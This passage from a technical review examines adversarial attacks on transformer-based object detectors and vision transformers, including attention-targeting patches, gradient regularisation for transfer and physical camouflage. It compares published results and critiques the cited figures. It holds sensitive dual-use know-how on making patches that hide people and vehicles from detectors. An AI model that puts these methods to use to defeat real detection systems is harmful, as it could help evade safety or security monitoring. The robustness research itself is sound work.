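L_En = Σⱼ Σᵢ a(uⱼ, oᵢ)

where the uⱼ are the tokens under the patch, the oᵢ the other tokens in the box, and a the attention score between them. The attacker makes this sum as large as possible. During optimisation, the patch takes random positions inside the box. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, the first argument of a supplies the query and the second the key. Read literally, the formula makes the patch attend to the object, while their stated aim is to draw the model's focus towards the patch, which would need the reverse order. This may just be loose notation.

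To check that the attack is local, they divided the average gain in attention on object tokens by the gain on background tokens. The ratio was 4.8 for LQA and 1.3 for Patch-Fool.

The second loss concerns the decoder's cross-attention, which Attention-Fool left alone. Each decoder layer adds what an object query has read from the image to the query's previous content, called the residual. Wang and colleagues found that in DETR the result resembles the residual more and more from layer to layer, which leaves less room for anything the patch has put into the encoder's output. They split the result into the contribution of each encoder token and that of the residual, and normalise these into shares. If J_res is the residual's share, the decoder loss is

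L_De = log J_res

and the attacker minimises it. A smaller residual share gives the encoder's tokens more weight, but this applies to clean tokens as well as patched ones, so the loss doesn't favour the patch by itself.

Another loss pushes the predictions towards "background", and a further one keeps the patch smooth. The relative weights of the encoder, decoder and background losses vary during optimisation, depending on how each loss has changed in recent steps.

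#### The transfer test

Wang and colleagues compared LQA with five other attacks, using DETR as the surrogate for all of them. AdvPatch, the baseline, only raises the background scores, and T-SEA also varies the images and the surrogate. Patch-Fool attracts attention from the whole image. Pay No Attention (PNA) and Gradient Normalization Scaling (GNS) alter the gradients the attacker follows so that the patch depends less on the surrogate.

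At test time, the patch was centred on each person and sized at 0.13 times the height of the person's box. A square patch of this size covers about 4% of a box that is two and a half times as tall as it is wide. The table shows results on the INRIA Person photographs. The first row gives the AP for "person" at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and the other rows give the number of points by which each attack lowered it (digital, transferred, detection).

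| | Anchor-DETR | DAB-DETR | Conditional DETR | Deformable DETR | DINO | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP without a patch | 80.87 | 79.81 | 75.04 | 81.19 | 84.98 | 80.38 |
| Fall: AdvPatch | 32.74 | 26.35 | 38.29 | 36.48 | 16.68 | 30.11 |
| Fall: T-SEA | 36.70 | 34.60 | 55.52 | 41.25 | 18.28 | 37.27 |
| Fall: Patch-Fool | 33.75 | 33.88 | 56.30 | 42.54 | 12.53 | 35.76 |
| Fall: PNA | 31.11 | 29.41 | 57.38 | 49.08 | 23.50 | 38.10 |
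| Fall: GNS | 34.41 | 37.47 | 57.26 | 45.19 | 22.13 | 39.29 |
| Fall: LQA | 64.38 | 60.37 | 68.53 | 56.62 | 38.45 | 57.67 |

Wang and colleagues report LQA's improvement over the second-best method as about 20% in their abstract and up to 18.38% in their introduction. The 18.38 is the difference between the mean AP drops of LQA and GNS (57.67 − 39.29), so it is in AP points and applies only to this dataset. The 20% looks like the same number rounded up. In relative terms, LQA's mean drop is 47% larger than that of GNS.

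On photographs of people from COCO, they report a smaller lead for LQA over GNS, 4.97 points, but this relies on a mean that doesn't match the individual values. LQA's five falls are 47.95, 43.35, 36.08, 37.93 and 30.81, which average 39.22, while the table gives a mean of 33.82. If the individual values are right, the lead is 10.37 points.

Deformable attention gave no special protection in this test. Even AdvPatch, which does not target attention, lowered Deformable DETR's score more than it lowered the scores of Anchor-DETR and DAB-DETR, neither of which uses deformable attention. DINO held up best against every method on INRIA, with an AP of 46.53 under LQA, compared with 24.57 for Deformable DETR. DINO was the only target with a Swin backbone, while the other four used ResNet-50. The backbone may therefore matter more for transfer than the type of attention, although DINO also differs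 from the others in its training and queries.

Most of LQA's gain comes from the encoder loss. AdvPatch alone caused a mean fall of 30.11 points. Adding the decoder loss raised this to 34.41, adding the encoder loss raised it to 51.98, and adding both raised it to 57.67. The result also depends heavily on how the losses are balanced. With equal, fixed weights, the mean fall was only 38.41, below that of GNS and well below the result with only the encoder loss added, so LQA's lead can't be credited to the attack on attention alone.

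Wang and colleagues tested the patch physically by displaying it on a tablet screen, filming the scene with a phone and running Anchor-DETR and Deformable DETR on the video (physical, transferred, detection). They show frames from four moments, up to 12 seconds into the recording, but give no success rate. They also report that lighting, viewing angle and the display medium significantly affected the result. Because a screen emits its own light, the test doesn't show how well a patch printed on paper would work.

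### Corrupting attention across the whole image

Jayasundara and colleagues use a full-image perturbation of at most 8/255 per pixel instead of a patch. They first run the detector on the clean image and select the tokens inside the boxes of detected objects. For each of these tokens, they compute a corrupted version of its attention logits in the last encoder layer. They then adjust the image with ten steps of PGD to bring the real logits as close as possible to the corrupted ones, using a loss that doesn't include the detector's predictions.

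They tried four corruptions. Dispersion makes a token's attention uniform, re-ranking reverses the order of its logits, and permutation shuffles the logits among the keys at random. Peak suppression moves the highest logit to the least-attended key and sets all the others to the lowest value.

With deformable attention, they apply the same operations to the weights of the K sampling points and leave the offsets out of the loss. The table gives detection mAP on COCO for digital, white-box attacks on DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone and DINO with Swin-L.

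| Detector | No attack | Random noise of the same size | Dispersion | Re-ranking | Permutation | Peak suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 42.1 | 39.9 | 0.97 | 1.28 | 2.58 | 2.48 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8 | 56.2 | 4.73 | 1.44 | 9.22 | 1.59 |

The random noise rules out perturbation size as the explanation. Jayasundara and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the attention distribution itself, but their experiment doesn't fully support this, especially for DINO. DINO's attention weights are a projection of each token's content, so an attacker can change them only by changing the content, and the damaged content may be what ruins the detections. For Attention-Fool, Lovisotto and colleagues restored the clean key in the attacked model, and the detections recovered. Jayasundara and colleagues report no equivalent test with clean attention weights.

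On DETR, the attack's effect depended on the encoder layer it targeted. Dispersion in the third layer alone left an mAP of 7.36. Attacking all six layers together left an mAP of 1.03, no better than attacking the last layer alone.

In digital tests where both detectors had a ResNet-50 backbone, perturbations made on DETR reduced DINO's mAP from 49.2 to 12.19, and those made on DINO reduced DETR's from 42.1 to 12.35. The attack therefore transferred in both directions between DETR's dense attention and DINO's deformable attention. The shared backbone design may partly explain this, since the perturbation passes through it in both models. Jayasundara and colleagues cite Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024), *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, for a similar pattern, in which attacks transferred readily among DETR variants but much less well to Faster R-CNN.

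#### Comparison with AFOG

The main competing attack in these experiments is the Attention-Focused Offensive Gradient attack (AFOG), which Yahn, Tekin and colleagues presented in 2025 in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*. The "attention" in its name refers to a learned map of pixel weights, not the detector's own attention. AFOG multiplies the perturbation by this map and updates both to make the detector's boxes and classes wrong. The map concentrates the attack on the most sensitive parts of each image. Across the detectors tested, the map improved the attack by 15.1% on average.

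AFOG also works against convolutional detectors. On the PASCAL VOC benchmark, it reduced the scores of YOLOv3, SSD and Faster R-CNN from between 67 and 83 on clean images to below 3. A collapse under a full-image perturbation is therefore not evidence of a weakness specific to transformers.

With the same limit of 8/255 and ten steps, Jayasundara and colleagues obtained lower scores than AFOG on seven of eight detectors. They left out AFOG-V, a variant that tries to make every object vanish, so the table adds its results from Yahn and colleagues. Jayasundara and colleagues used dispersion as the corruption for all eight models (digital, white-box, detection).

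| Detector and backbone | Clean | AFOG | AFOG-V | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 0.97 |
| DETR, ResNet-101 | 43.5 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 0.93 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 4.18 |
| DINO, ConvNeXt | 55.4 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.98 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 4.73 |
| DINO, InternImage | 56.9 | 7.3 | 2.8 | 5.75 |
| DINO, FocalNet | 58.5 | 7.3 | 2.5 | 4.12 |
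| DINO, EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 11.56 |

Attacking the attention directly is clearly stronger on both DETR models, but on all six DINO models AFOG-V, which doesn't target the attention, does better than dispersion. Re-ranking beats AFOG-V on Swin-L, at 1.44 against 2.4, but Jayasundara and colleagues don't give re-ranking scores for the other DINO backbones. Their case for attacking attention directly is therefore much stronger for dense attention than for deformable attention.

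The supplement to *Adversarial Attention Deficit* reports that whole-image noise of up to 32/255 per pixel leaves Deformable DETR's AP unchanged at 50%, which seems to contradict the results above. AFOG cut the same detector's mAP from 44.5 to 4.8 with a quarter of that noise budget. The results probably differ because of how the perturbations were optimised. AFOG computes a new perturbation for each image, which has far more effect than noise that is random or shared by many images. Consistent with this, random noise in the DINO test lowered the score by only 0.6 points. The result in the supplement is therefore poor evidence that Deformable DETR resists optimised perturbations.

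### What full-image results mean for patches

A full-image perturbation changes the object's own pixels, so it can alter the object's tokens directly. A patch beside the object can affect those tokens only through the backbone or through attention, and deformable attention restricts the second route. DINO's near-total failure under a full-image perturbation therefore doesn't show that a small patch could cause the same failure, though it does show that deformable attention provides no general robustness and that an attacker with the weights can find inputs that make it fail.

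AFOG and the attack by Jayasundara and colleagues also start from scratch for each image, and neither has a physical version. More direct evidence on patches against deformable attention comes from Alam and colleagues' white-box test on 40 images and from the transfer results for LQA, which places the patch on the person.

Jayasundara and colleagues nevertheless list Attention-Fool in the same table as the full-image attacks, with an mAP of 21.0 on DETR, beside 4.1 for AFOG and 0.97 for their own method. They took the 21.0 from Yahn and colleagues, who had copied it from the original study by Lovisotto and colleagues. That study used 100 images, on which DETR scored 53.00 without a patch. The two full-image attacks were tested on 5,000 images, on which DETR scored 42.1 without an attack. Attention-Fool removed 32 points, or about 60% of the clean score, and AFOG removed 38 points, or about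 90%.

Even the percentages aren't directly comparable across attacks. Attention-Fool changed only a small area near one corner of the image, while the other attacks could change all of it. The ranking also depends on the backbone. On DETR with ResNet-101, the Attention-Fool patch left an mAP of 2.07 on its 100 images, and AFOG left 5.2 on the larger set.

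## Regularising attention weights and feature variance to improve transfer

An attacker without access to the target detector has to optimise the patch on a surrogate, and the patch tends to exploit features that only the surrogate has. Several methods are meant to prevent this by weakening the surrogate's strongest internal connections during optimisation. Attention weight regularisation (AWR) masks the largest attention weights, and feature variance regularisation (FVR) zeroes the feature channels that vary most. Together they form Jacobian matrix regularisation (JMR), a method for attacking ViT-based detectors.

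Here the attacker applies regularisation while optimising the patch, whereas the term usually refers to something developers do while training a model, to keep it from fitting its training data too closely. The masks exist only in the attacker's copy of the surrogate, whose weights don't change, and the finished patch is then used against an unmodified target. Jacobian regularisation is also the name of a defence that the developer applies while training the detector.

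### Why a patch overfits its surrogate

To decide how to change a pixel, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to that pixel. The pixel affects the loss along many paths in the surrogate, through different tokens, attention heads, feature channels and layers. By the chain rule, each path contributes the product of the derivatives along it, and the gradient is the sum of these contributions. A path with large derivatives at several steps can contribute more than all the others combined.

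A single attention head can show the effect. In this invented example, a query divides its attention among four tokens, in a layer deep enough that every token already contains some information about the patch. The path gradient measures how the loss responds to one patch pixel through a token's value, before the attention weight scales it.

| Token | Attention weight | Path gradient | Contribution | Share of the signal |
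|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 4 | 2.80 | 90% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 3% |
| 4 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 2% |

The concentration does the most harm when the path gradients have opposite signs. Suppose those of tokens 2 to 4 are −1 instead of 1. The sum is then 2.80 − 0.30 = 2.50, so the attacker brightens the pixel. If the target detector has no counterpart to the path through token 1, this lowers the loss and weakens the attack. Without that path, the attacker would have darkened the pixel, which is right for this target but wrong for one that shares the path.

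Blocking strong paths therefore helps only if they are mostly specific to the surrogate. Detectors trained on similar photographs probably share many useful features, and some of the strongest paths may use those features. Experiments are needed to show whether blocking these paths improves transfer on balance, and most so far have used image classifiers.

### Ignoring the attention gradient

*Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Pay No Attention (PNA) attack. As described earlier, the gradient has two parts, because a change in the tokens can reach a head's output through the attention weights or through the values. PNA sets the attention part to zero. The surrogate computes its attention weights as usual in the forward pass, but the attacker treats them as constants when computing the gradient.

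To test the idea, they divided the 12 attention layers of the classifier ViT-B/16 into three groups of four and tried all eight combinations of keeping and skipping the attention gradient. Each attack digitally perturbed the full image by at most 16/255 per pixel, over ten optimisation steps, and was transferred to target image classifiers. Skipping the gradient in all 12 layers worked best, fooling the target models on 42.47% of images on average. Keeping it in every layer worked worst, at 29.92% in the text and 26.97% in a later table.

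Wei and colleagues give two reasons why skipping the attention gradient improves transfer. First, they consider attention highly specific to each model, so a perturbation that relies on it is less likely to work on other models. Second, skipping the gradient makes the attack treat each region of the image more independently, and earlier work on convolutional networks had found that perturbations transfer worse when their parts depend strongly on one another.

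The size of the effect is surprising, because Lovisotto and colleagues found that the attention part was typically only about a twentieth of the value part in the early layers. But that figure is a median, and the ratio was much higher in the last layers of some classifiers. The attack also uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so even a small term can flip that sign when the larger contributions nearly cancel. Either could explain the result, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

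PNA doesn't solve the problem in the four-token example. The attention weights there are fixed and every contribution comes through the values, so token 1 still supplies 90% of the signal.

#### Changing only part of the image at each step

The same study introduced PatchOut. A vision transformer divides each image into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels and turns them into tokens. At each step, PatchOut updates the perturbation in 130 of these squares, chosen at random. The "patches" in its name are these squares, not adversarial patches. Wei and colleagues compare the method to dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it can't depend too heavily on any one. If the attack updates far fewer squares at a time, ten steps are too few to build a strong perturbation.

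They also added an L2 term to the loss, which rewards a large overall change to the image. The table shows the average success rate of each combination, with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate. The last column covers adversarially trained convolutional networks.

| Components | Vision transformers | Convolutional networks | Adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.97 | 10.63 | 5.50 |
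| PatchOut | 34.92 | 12.55 | 7.07 |
| L2 term | 37.79 | 16.55 | 10.00 |
| PNA | 42.47 | 18.75 | 10.97 |
| PatchOut and L2 term | 48.82 | 24.55 | 14.67 |
| PNA and L2 term | 49.69 | 22.36 | 13.54 |
| All three | 59.15 | 36.23 | 23.87 |

PNA gave the largest improvement of any single component, but the L2 term alone gave about two thirds as much on vision transformers. That term does not involve attention, so the full method's success only partly supports skipping attention gradients.

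Averaged over four surrogates, the complete method fooled vision transformers on 58.67% of images and ordinary convolutional networks on 42.61%, compared with 49.10% and 35.63% for a standard attack with momentum. On adversarially trained networks, the complete method reached 22.38% and the standard attack 21.53%. Adding momentum to the complete method raised its rates to 59.70% on vision transformers, 48.79% on ordinary convolutional networks and 30.13% on adversarially trained networks.

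PatchOut is hard to apply to a small adversarial patch. A patch that covers a single square leaves nothing to select from, and one that covers four squares allows far less variety than a whole image with 196. The attacker could leave out smaller areas of the patch instead, but that would be a different method that needs its own tests.

### Removing or shrinking extreme gradients

Token Gradient Regularization (TGR) acts directly on concentrated gradients. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers with Token Gradient Regularization*, argue that extreme gradients tend to come from features specific to the surrogate. As the gradient travels back from the loss to the image, TGR changes it at three places in each transformer block:

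- Where the block computes queries, keys and values, TGR ranks the tokens by their gradients in each channel and zeroes the k highest and k lowest.
- It does the same in the MLP, the small network that processes each token after attention.
- In the table of attention weights, it looks for extreme gradients in each head and zeroes the whole row and column of each. This cuts off everything the query in question reads, and everything that other tokens read from the key.

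TGR also multiplies the gradients in these components by a scaling factor. A transformer block has connections that bypass its attention layer and MLP, so scaling down the gradients inside those components gives the bypasses more influence.

In the four-token example, TGR would remove the contribution of 2.80 through token 1. TGR selects by gradient size and AWR by attention weight, so they can select different tokens. If token 1 had a path gradient of 0.1 and token 3 had one of 4, their contributions would be 0.07 and 0.40. AWR would still mask token 1, but TGR would remove the contribution through token 3.

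#### Shrinking instead of removing

Ming, Ren and colleagues, in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attack on Vision Transformer*, a study presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, object that the largest gradients may also belong to the most important features. Their method, Adaptive Token Tuning (ATT), shrinks these gradients instead of zeroing them. In layer l, it multiplies them by

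γ + λ (1 − √(Φₗ / Φₗ₊₁))

where Φ is the variance of the token gradients in a layer, γ is 0.5 and λ is 0.01. The second term makes the variance more even from layer to layer. With these settings it usually changes little. If the variance in one layer is four times that in the next, the factor is 0.49 instead of 0.50. Applied to the four-token example, ATT would roughly halve the contribution through token 1, which would still supply 82% of the signal.

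ATT also zeroes the attention gradients in the deeper layers and reduces them in the earlier ones, so it includes a partial version of PNA. It replaces PatchOut's random choice of squares with one that favours those most important to the surrogate's decision, and it leaves out more squares as the optimisation continues.

Ming and colleagues tested PNA, TGR and ATT under the same conditions, on 1,000 images, with momentum and without leaving out any squares. The table gives the percentage of images that the target models misclassified, again with full-image perturbations of at most 16/255 (digital, transferred, classification). Three of the convolutional targets had undergone adversarial training.

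| Surrogate | Targets | Momentum only | PNA | TGR | ATT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Transformers | 49.9 | 62.8 | 69.8 | 77.4 |
| PiT-B | Transformers | 36.7 | 63.9 | 78.7 | 85.9 |
| CaiT-S/24 | Transformers | 70.1 | 79.2 | 84.8 | 91.2 |
| Visformer-S | Transformers | 42.5 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 67.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | Convolutional | 24.9 | 33.4 | 36.9 | 43.9 |
| PiT-B | Convolutional | 25.6 | 44.2 | 55.7 | 63.6 |
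| CaiT-S/24 | Convolutional | 36.6 | 44.7 | 46.3 | 60.5 |
| Visformer-S | Convolutional | 32.1 | 40.7 | 48.7 | 61.7 |

The methods rank in the same order in every row, which is good evidence that changing the gradients inside the surrogate improves transfer between classifiers. Zhang and colleagues report that TGR improves on the best earlier attack by 8.8% on transformers and 6.2% on convolutional networks. These figures are percentage points, since they match the average differences between PNA and TGR in this table.

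The choice of surrogate matters as much as the choice of method. An attack using only momentum, with CaiT-S/24 as the surrogate, had a higher success rate on transformers than ATT did with Visformer-S.

Ming and colleagues report that the complete version of ATT improves on earlier methods by an average of 10.1%. This is the mean across three groups of target models, two of which are convolutional. On transformers alone, ATT improved on TGR with PatchOut by 4.9 points. Against adversarially trained transformers, ATT had almost no advantage over TGR. With PiT-B as the surrogate, ATT raised the error rate of one such model from 13.9% on clean images to 29.1%, compared with 28.8% for TGR.

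#### Is lower variance the reason?

The experiments with ATT don't establish why it works. Ming and colleagues prove that shrinking the largest gradient lowers the variance of the gradients, but they acknowledge that they have no theoretical support for the link between lower variance and better transfer. In their tests, a larger λ made the variance more even across layers without consistently improving transfer, which counts against a simple relationship between the two.

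Their ablation study, which tests each part of the method separately, is hard to interpret because the same numbers appear in two tables with different labels. For ViT-B/16, one table lists a 70.4% success rate on transformers for changing only the attention component's gradients, while the other lists it for adaptive shrinking alone, without the reduction of attention gradients. These are different experiments, so at least one label must be wrong.

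They also used attack success rates to choose how many layers' attention gradients to zero. These rates are far below the nearly 100% that the attacks reached on the surrogates, so they must include results on target models, which an attacker without access to the target couldn't measure. But the choice changed the average rate by less than two points, so it can't explain most of ATT's lead.

TGR could work less well for adversarial patches than for full-image attacks. Zeroing the gradients of a few tokens in a full-image attack leaves many other regions to change, but a patch covers only a few tokens. These may well have extreme gradients because the attacker is optimising them to disrupt the model, so zeroing those gradients could remove much of the information needed to improve the patch. Shrinking the gradients would be safer, but these studies tested TGR and ATT only with full-image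 perturbations.

### Masking attention weights and feature channels

*Empowering Physical Attacks With Jacobian Matrix Regularization Against ViT-Based Detectors* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2024) develops JMR for physical patches against detectors that analyse drone images. The method alters the training images as a whole and locally to prepare the patches for varied scenes. The patches don't need to line up with the image squares that the transformer turns into tokens.

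According to the paper's abstract, the FVR part of JMR calculates the variance of each feature channel in certain layers and zeroes the features in the highest-variance channels, while the AWR part masks the largest self-attention weights. The abstract doesn't specify which layers FVR uses, how many channels or weights are masked, or whether AWR acts in the forward pass, the backward pass or both. The chain-rule explanation that follows is therefore a reconstruction, not the published derivation.

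The Jacobian matrix of a network contains the derivative of every output with respect to every input. For a network with L layers, it is the product of the layers' own Jacobians,

J = J_L · … · J₂ · J₁

The gradient used to optimise the patch is the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output, multiplied by J. Removing an attention weight or a feature channel sets some entries in one of these factors to zero, which blocks every path through them. This presumably explains the method's name.

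#### A worked example for each mask

Masking the largest attention weight in the four-token example removes the contribution of 2.80. The other three tokens, whose weights total 0.30, now supply 50%, 33% and 17% of the signal. The patch can then improve only by working through several tokens.

If AWR masks the weight before softmax, softmax rescales the remaining weights to 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. If it masks the weight afterwards, they stay at 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 unless the attacker rescales them. Rescaling increases all three contributions by the same factor, so within this one head it doesn't affect an attack that uses only the sign of the gradient. In a whole network it does, because it gives this head more influence relative to other heads and the bypass.

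For FVR, suppose a layer has four channels, each measured at four positions in the image. The first channel has the values 0, 8, 0 and 8, so its variance is 16. The other three alternate between 3 and 5, so each has a variance of 1. The first channel therefore accounts for 84% of the total variance of 19. After FVR zeroes the first channel, each of the others accounts for a third of the remaining variance.

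But variance is only an indirect measure of influence. If the next layer gives a strongly varying channel almost no weight, zeroing that channel hardly affects the gradient. A channel may also vary strongly because it distinguishes objects from background, in which case other detectors probably have a similar one. FVR would then hide a feature that a transferable patch should attack.

The variance in FVR is how much the features themselves vary, whereas TGR and ATT try to reduce variation among gradients.

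#### Forward and backward masks

PNA, TGR and ATT's gradient rules change only the backward pass. The surrogate makes its normal prediction, and the attacker alters the resulting gradient. Setting features to zero, as FVR does, also changes the prediction if the attacker does it in the forward pass. The attacker then computes the loss on a surrogate weakened by the loss of some of its most active channels.

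Masking channels and attention weights could help the patch transfer because the patch would have to fool a surrogate detector that uses other evidence for the object. But if the masks remove too much, the surrogate may no longer find the object even without a patch, and the attacker would learn little about how to hide it. The share of channels and weights to mask is therefore probably critical.

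The attacker could also recalculate the mask at every step. A path that becomes dominant would then soon be blocked, so the patch would have to spread its effect. With a fixed mask, the patch could overfit the remaining paths.

Zhang and colleagues report testing JMR on "typical detectors" in digital and physical drone scenes, and describe its transferability as competitive with the best existing methods. The abstract gives no scores and doesn't separate the contributions of FVR, AWR and the altered training images, so we can't use it to estimate how much either mask improves transfer.

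### Why some attacks seek attention and others mask it

Attention-Fool increases the attention that a patch receives, while AWR masks the largest attention weights, because the two methods address different problems. Attention-Fool is meant to find the most damaging weakness of a detector whose weights the attacker knows. It moves one key towards that detector's queries, but another detector's queries may lie in a different direction. AWR masks some of the surrogate's strongest paths, which is meant to make the patch rely on features that other detectors share.

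Using both on the same attention weights would be self-defeating. If the patch gained the largest weight in a layer, AWR would mask it, and the attacker would gain little more from capturing attention there. The finished patch may still attract attention in the target model, where no mask is active, but the optimisation doesn't depend on it.

Attention-Fool replaces the small gradient through the attention weights with a stronger signal, while PNA discards it because the little information it carries is mostly specific to the surrogate model.

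In tests by Ming and colleagues, PNA, TGR and ATT didn't show the expected loss of white-box strength. All three fooled the surrogates themselves on 99.7% to 100% of images. A full-image perturbation of 16/255 is strong enough to fool the surrogate even with a restricted gradient, so the tests couldn't reveal a moderate loss. A small patch has less room to compensate for the restriction, so a loss is more likely.

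Attacks that increase attention can also transfer. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, LQA, which increases attention within the object's box, transferred better than PNA within the DETR family. Two detectors may both tend to focus on objects even if their largest individual attention weights differ. An attack on that shared tendency could then transfer, while one that depends on a single key might not.

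### Attention maps and altered scenes

Before JMR, much of the same group had tried another way of removing surrogate-specific detail. In *Transferable Physical Attack against Object Detection with Separable Attention*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2022) optimised a camouflage pattern for the surface of a vehicle. Their "attention" is a heat map, calculated with a version of Grad-CAM, that shows which parts of the image contribute most to the detector's confidence. It doesn't involve queries and keys, so the method can be applied to convolutional detectors, which have no self-attention.

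The attack lowers the heat map's values on the vehicle (the foreground) and raises them in the background. With S_f and S_b as the mean values in the two areas, and T_f and T_b as the means of the k highest values in each, the loss to minimise is

L = α₁ (S_f − S_b) + α₂ (T_f / S_f − T_b / S_b)

where α₁ and α₂ set the balance between the averages and the peaks. Two further terms keep the pattern smooth and close to printable colours.

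Heat maps contain noise that differs between models. To reduce it, Zhang and colleagues randomly flip, scale and shift the image, calculate a map for each version, realign the maps and average them. The vehicle stays prominent in all the maps, while much of the noise moves and averages out. Using three transformed versions instead of none raised attack success rates by about 20%, but adding a fourth weakened the attack on some detectors. Unlike AWR, this method keeps the surrogate's strongest responses and removes unstable ones.

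They optimised the pattern on four convolutional detectors and tested it on six targets, including Deformable DETR. The table compares the pattern's attack success rate on Deformable DETR with those of three earlier methods: the Full-coverage Camouflage Attack (FCA), Dual Attention Suppression (DAS) and the Attention-guided Transfer Attack (ATA). These transfer results are digital, because the vehicle and its surroundings came from computer graphics and the driving simulator CARLA.

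| Surrogate | FCA | DAS | ATA | Separable attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 71.7 | 66.8 | 43.3 | 68.5 |
| YOLOv5 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 3.8 | 83.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 50.8 | 44.8 | 16.8 | 56.2 |
| RetinaNet | 45.5 | 44.8 | 41.7 | 52.2 |

The method was best with three of the four surrogates, and the results show that a pattern can transfer from a convolutional detector to a detection transformer. The test made transfer easier by using detectors that had all trained on the same drone photographs and then on images from the same simulator, so the targets probably had more in common with the surrogates than a detector trained by someone else would. It also let the pattern cover much more of the object than a typical patch does.

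The attack looks stronger when measured by success rate than by the fall in average precision (AP). With YOLOv5 as the surrogate, the pattern hid the vehicle from Deformable DETR in 83.3% of cases, but AP fell only from 90.3% to 59.7%. The detector apparently still found many of the hidden vehicles with scores below the threshold, and these detections count towards AP.

The best loss for transfer also depended on the target detector. With YOLOv3 as the surrogate, lowering foreground attention alone achieved a success rate of 76.2% on Faster R-CNN, while raising background attention alone achieved 24.2%. On Deformable DETR, raising background attention alone achieved 71.2%, compared with 64.8% for lowering foreground attention alone and 68.5% for doing both. An attacker who tuned the loss only on convolutional detectors might therefore choose the wrong balance for a detection transformer.

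Heat maps may also be less useful when the surrogate is a transformer. ATA targets heat maps too, and when Wei and colleagues used it with vision transformers as surrogates, it fooled each target model on fewer than 4% of images. They say this is because the important regions differ much more between vision transformers than between convolutional networks. The separable-attention study used only convolutional surrogates and doesn't test this explanation.

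#### Light spots and shadows

In *Pattern Corruption-Assisted Physical Attacks Against Object Detection in UAV Remote Sensing*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2024) vary the scene instead of the network, adding light spots, shadows and similar corruptions around the target object while optimising a patch. They argue that this moves the images closer to the surrogate's decision boundary, where its output changes, and makes the patch transfer better. They also train a small network to generate the patch's pixels instead of adjusting them directly.

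The abstract reports that the method outperformed earlier attacks in digital and physical tests, but gives no scores. Corrupted scenes could contribute to this result in two ways. They may prevent the patch from depending on details that matter only to the surrogate, which would improve transfer. They also resemble outdoor changes in light, so a printed patch could work better in physical tests even if it transferred no better between detectors. Testing the patch on the surrogate in the same physical scenes would separate the two effects.

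Pattern corruption and JMR could in principle be combined, since pattern corruption changes the input while JMR changes the surrogate's internal calculations. PatchOut and PNA combine in a similar way, and in Wei and colleagues' ablation, PatchOut improved the attack further when PNA and the L2 term were already in use.

### Evidence from detectors

The classifier results don't automatically apply to patches against detectors. A detector makes many predictions per image, a patch can change only a small area, and many detection transformers have a convolutional backbone, which has no attention weights to mask. If a patch overfits mainly to the ResNet in front of DETR's encoder, masking attention weights in the encoder may do little to reduce that overfitting. FVR could still help, because convolutional layers also have feature channels.

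Ming and colleagues tested ATT on detectors only in a visual demonstration. They generated full-image perturbations on the classifier ViT-B and ran the altered images through the convolutional detectors Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN, SSD, RetinaNet and FCOS. The example images show more confident errors with ATT than with TGR. They show that such transfer is possible, but without success rates it is unclear how often it happens.

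The comparison by Wang and colleagues is more informative for patches because it included PNA. On the pedestrian photographs, PNA lowered AP by an average of 8 points more than the baseline patch (digital, transferred, detection). The improvement was 12.6 points on Deformable DETR and 6.8 on DINO, but PNA did slightly worse than the baseline on Anchor-DETR. T-SEA, which varies the images and the surrogate, did almost as well as PNA on average. Skipping attention gradients can help a patch transfer within the DETR family, but other kinds of variation help about as much.

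That PNA patch came from a surrogate with dense attention. With a deformable-attention surrogate, the attacker would also have to decide how to handle the sampling offsets, because PNA treats attention weights as constants but the gradient could still flow through the positions each query samples. AWR has a related problem. Each head samples only a few points per query, so masking the largest weight may remove much of the information. *Adversarial Attention Deficit* reports experiments that support treating deformable attention as a separate case. But the older attack that failed in those experiments tried to attract attention, so its failure doesn't show that masking attention during the optimisation would also fail.

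The most recent detector on which Wang and colleagues tested PNA is DINO, introduced in 2022, and the result was positive but modest. For AWR and FVR, the JMR abstract claims only that transfer is competitive, without naming the detectors. The case for these two masks on current detectors therefore rests mostly on an analogy with classifiers, where similar methods clearly work.

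## How well patches transfer between detectors

Patches can transfer better in one direction than the other. A patch made on DETR may work well on a YOLO detector even if patches made on YOLO detectors have little effect on DETR. To measure this difference, researchers need to use the same photographs, patch size and scoring in both directions. They also need a control patch, such as a plain grey square, to show how much of the effect comes just from covering part of the object.

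### Between convolutional detectors and a transformer

Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper (2023), in *Patch of Invisibility*, made patches against five detectors and tested each patch on the other four. Tiny-YOLOv3, Tiny-YOLOv4, YOLOv5s and SSD-L are convolutional, while L-DETR is transformer-based. All five were trained on COCO and took 416 by 416 pixel images, and the patch size was 25% of the person's bounding box.

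The patches are "naturalistic", meaning they resemble pictures of real things. BigGAN, a network that generates realistic images, turns a list of 120 numbers into a patch. At each step, the researchers made variants of the list by adding random noise, pasted the resulting patches into photographs, and moved the list towards the variants that had lowered the detector's "person" scores. This requires up to 110,000 queries to the detector but no gradients. Forty people rated the patches' naturalness at an average of 72.3 out of 100, compared with 14.6 for patches by Thys and colleagues.

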